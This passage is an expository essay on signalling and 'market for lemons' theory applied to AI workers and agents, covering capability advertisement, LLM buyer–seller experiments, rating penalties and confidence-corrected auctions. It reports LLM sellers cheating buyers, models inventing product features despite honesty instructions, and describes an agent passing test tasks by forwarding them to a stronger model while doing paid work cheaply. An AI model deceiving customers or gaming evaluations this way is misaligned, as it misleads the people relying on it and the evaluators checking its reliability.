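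Vaccari also found that if several companies sell the same tool, competition removes the subscription fee and signals fully reveal ability again, but only if capable people can afford the extra output. In the two-seller example without a fee, a capable seller would need a quality of 300 to deter imitators. This would cost 54, but the seller can spend at most 40.

A buyer can also ask for evidence that the tool can't produce, such as a supervised work trial. If the buyer can make the trial long enough to cost an imitator the whole premium of 60, and capable sellers can still afford it, the types separate no matter what the tool costs. A shorter trial may only turn full pooling into partial pooling.

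*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) analyzes workers who can buy finished output from an AI industry and submit it as their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, there is always an equilibrium in which employers learn every worker's ability, even though all workers pay the same price per unit.

Suppose output costs 0.5 a unit, cheap enough that workers buy all of it, and pay also rises by 0.5 for each unit submitted. Workers then keep the same amount however much they buy, so they may as well buy the amount that matches their true value. Employers can tell a worker worth 100 from one worth 40 because the first submits 120 more units. The better worker earns 60 more but pays all of it to the AI industry for the extra output.

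This separation depends on a tie, like the one between sellers who all paid 24 for a certificate. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also found equilibria in which workers who buy AI output pool, but they argue for the separating equilibrium because it survives two small changes to the model. In that equilibrium, the most able workers usually buy nothing. Unless AI output is very cheap, they have to work harder than before because less able workers are submitting more.

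The result changes if workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant. The price of AI output then falls to its ordinary market value, and what a worker submits no longer depends on how hard they work. Workers put in less effort than they should because they ignore the lasting skills that effort would build.

### Agents that advertise their skills

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, have begun to delegate work to one another. Under protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a list of its skills for other agents. The list includes instructions for requesting a task but not the agent's success rate.

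Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, models these lists as free claims by reliable and unreliable agents. Because the claims are free and every agent wants to look capable, both types make the same claims and pool. As in the earlier pool, none of them has a reason to pay for better reliability.

Mittal then adds a credential that costs reliable agents less than unreliable ones, and finds the same incentive conditions as for any other signal. If the credential is free for reliable agents, the types can separate when keeping up a false claim costs an unreliable agent more than the agent gains from it.

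The cost could come from test tasks with known answers, from evaluations that other people can repeat, or from a record of past results. Test tasks are less reliable when the seller is a program, because an agent that recognizes a test could forward it to a stronger model and do the paid work with a cheaper one. Passing the test this way would cost only as much as one answer from the stronger model. Hiding the tests among ordinary jobs would help, because the agent would have to use the stronger model for everything and would then be as reliable as it claimed.

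In Mittal's simulation, overclaiming collapses once its cost passes 0.37. That threshold is the difference between the success rates chosen for reliable agents (92%) and unreliable ones (55%). The simulation illustrates the theorem but provides no evidence about real agents, as Mittal acknowledges.

Pooling is especially harmful when agents delegate in chains. If five agents must each get their part right and their errors are independent, a chain of reliable agents succeeds 66% of the time, while a chain of unreliable agents succeeds 5% of the time.

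### Language models as buyers and sellers

In Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, the language model GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers in each repair market. Each buyer had a small or a large problem but didn't know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

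In one version, buyers could see which treatment they received, so sellers had to charge the price they had posted for it. Prices should then reveal a seller's incentives. A seller that charges 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one earns 3 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. A seller that charges 4 and 7 earns 2 on the cheap treatment but only 1 on the expensive one, so it earns more by always providing the cheap one.

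When buyers and sellers met only once, the buyers did the opposite of what this reasoning recommends. They avoided sellers who had been told to maximize their own profit and charged 5 and 9 on average, and all bought from sellers with no stated objective, who charged 4 and 7. But the sellers with equal mark-ups often intended to cheat as well, so the buyers who avoided them may have been better off. Equal mark-ups leave sellers with nothing to gain from cheating, but they are evidence of honesty only if sellers in that position don't cheat.

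The same models also played 16 rounds in a market where sellers could charge either price regardless of which treatment they had provided. Prices fell, and nearly all buyers were taking part by the fourth round. Profit-maximizing sellers almost always charged the high price for the cheap treatment. When buyers could recognize individual sellers from round to round, they kept returning to the ones who had cheated them as long as prices were low. As a group, these buyers earned $55 over the 16 rounds. Buyers earned $160 when sellers were anonymous, and would have earned about $102 if they had all stayed out of the market.

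Reputation helped when sellers had no stated objective. Buyers earned $184 with recognizable sellers and $103 with anonymous ones, and recognizable sellers cheated slightly less but still cheated most of the time. Standard theory predicts that reputation won't discipline selfish sellers in a game with a known last round, so its weak effect on them isn't surprising. It is harder to explain why buyers kept paying for a service that left them worse off than staying out. Erlei and Meub found that reputation had a more reliable effect in earlier experiments with people. Honesty improved most when sellers were told to care about fairness or about the buyer's income as well as their own, but a real seller would have little reason to give its agent that instruction.

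A platform can punish dishonest sellers if buyers don't. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite instructions to be honest. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, some from customers who hadn't been misled.

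Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating according to its complaint rate, D, and its current rating, r, on a scale from 0 to 1:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), or zero if D is below τ

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold τ is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so honest sellers mostly avoid the penalty. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because customers are less likely to question what a trusted seller tells them. With the study's λ of about 3.6, a top-rated seller receives a penalty 4.6 times as large as a seller rated zero with the same complaint rate.

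The penalty protected customers by moving sales away from sellers with low ratings, even when those sellers kept lying. The models wrote markedly more honest listings only when the researchers also added a note after each fall in the rating, asking the model to reconsider what might have caused it. Explaining the rating system in the instructions didn't lead to the same kind of self-correction. The incentive conditions assume that a seller notices a penalty and responds to it, which these sellers needed help to do. In a real market, the note would have to come from the seller's own software, though a seller losing sales would have a reason to add it. The platform also has to know or assume how quickly complaints decline as a seller becomes more trusted.

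In markets of AI agents, low bids may reflect strategy more than skill. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a job market in which eight language models and two simple programs chose each round whether to bid for work or train. A fixed formula picked the winners by weighing price against reputation. The model with the largest market share won its jobs at 55% of the posted budget on average. Two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, won at almost the same prices, 74% and 73% of the budget, but had average reputations of 2.8 and 3.4 stars.

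The market's rules also affected how much the agents invested in skill. When Chiu and colleagues published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. When the researchers tied pay to the quality of the work, agents trained more. Most sellers in earlier sections had fixed types, but these agents could become more capable, and stronger price competition gave them less reason to train.

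### Sellers who misjudge themselves

Signalling models assume that the seller knows its type. A language model may not know its own type, because it can give a wrong answer with complete confidence and misjudge how often it does so. Mittal describes agents that sincerely overrate themselves, but his proofs assume that each agent knows whether it is reliable.

Sincere overconfidence weakens any signal that works by penalizing lies. In the earlier bond example, capable sellers fail 10% of the time and less capable ones 40%, and a bond of 150 deters less capable sellers from imitating capable ones. Suppose a quarter of the less capable sellers believe they fail only 10% of the time. They expect to lose 15 on the bond, so they post it. If there are equal numbers of each type, only 80% of the sellers who post a bond are capable.

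A larger bond would deter deliberate imitators but not overconfident sellers. Even a bond of 400, the most a capable seller can afford, would not deter the overconfident ones, because they expect to lose only 40. They would stop only after forfeiting enough bonds to lower their estimate of their own ability. Conversely, a capable seller that underrates itself may not post a bond at all.

A test helps identify capable sellers regardless of what sellers believe about their own ability. Suppose 80% of sellers with a bond are capable, and a trial task is passed by 90% of capable sellers and 30% of less capable ones. If overconfident sellers pass no more often than other less capable sellers, a pass raises the probability that a seller with a bond is capable to 92%.

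Another remedy is to correct the seller's opinion of itself before using it. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), *Agora*, a system splits a problem into parts and auctions each part among several language models. Each model states how confident it is that it can solve the part. The system adjusts that figure using past results on similar tasks, and then computes the bid:

bid = (corrected confidence)^γ − β × cost

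The highest bid wins. The exponent γ, which is at most 1, makes small differences between high confidence levels matter less, and β sets the weight on cost.

For example, suppose one model is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, while another is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Their costs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.2 and 0.5. With γ at 1 and β at 0.1, the uncorrected bids are 0.93 and 0.75, so the overconfident model wins. The correction lowers the first bid to 0.58 and leaves the second at 0.75, so the more accurate model wins despite its higher cost.

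Zhou and colleagues report that their system answered 71.9% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it scored 93.3% against 89.5%, a difference of about one problem. On scientific programming, it barely beat the stronger model and did slightly worse than a rival method. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a correction based on competitive programming, a different kind of task. The gains don't measure the value of the correction alone, because splitting the problems into parts also contributed to them.

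Agora corrects for honest errors in sellers' claims, but not for lies. The models in it don't keep any payment for winning, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. An independent seller would gain from it, and could change its claims once it knew how the buyer adjusts them. Suppose every seller learned to state 95% confidence on every job. If the buyer corrected each seller separately, it would learn each one's average success rate but not which jobs that seller was good at. If it applied the same correction to all of them, it couldn't tell them apart. A seller with a poor record could also return under a new name, leaving the buyer no past results to use in correcting its claims.
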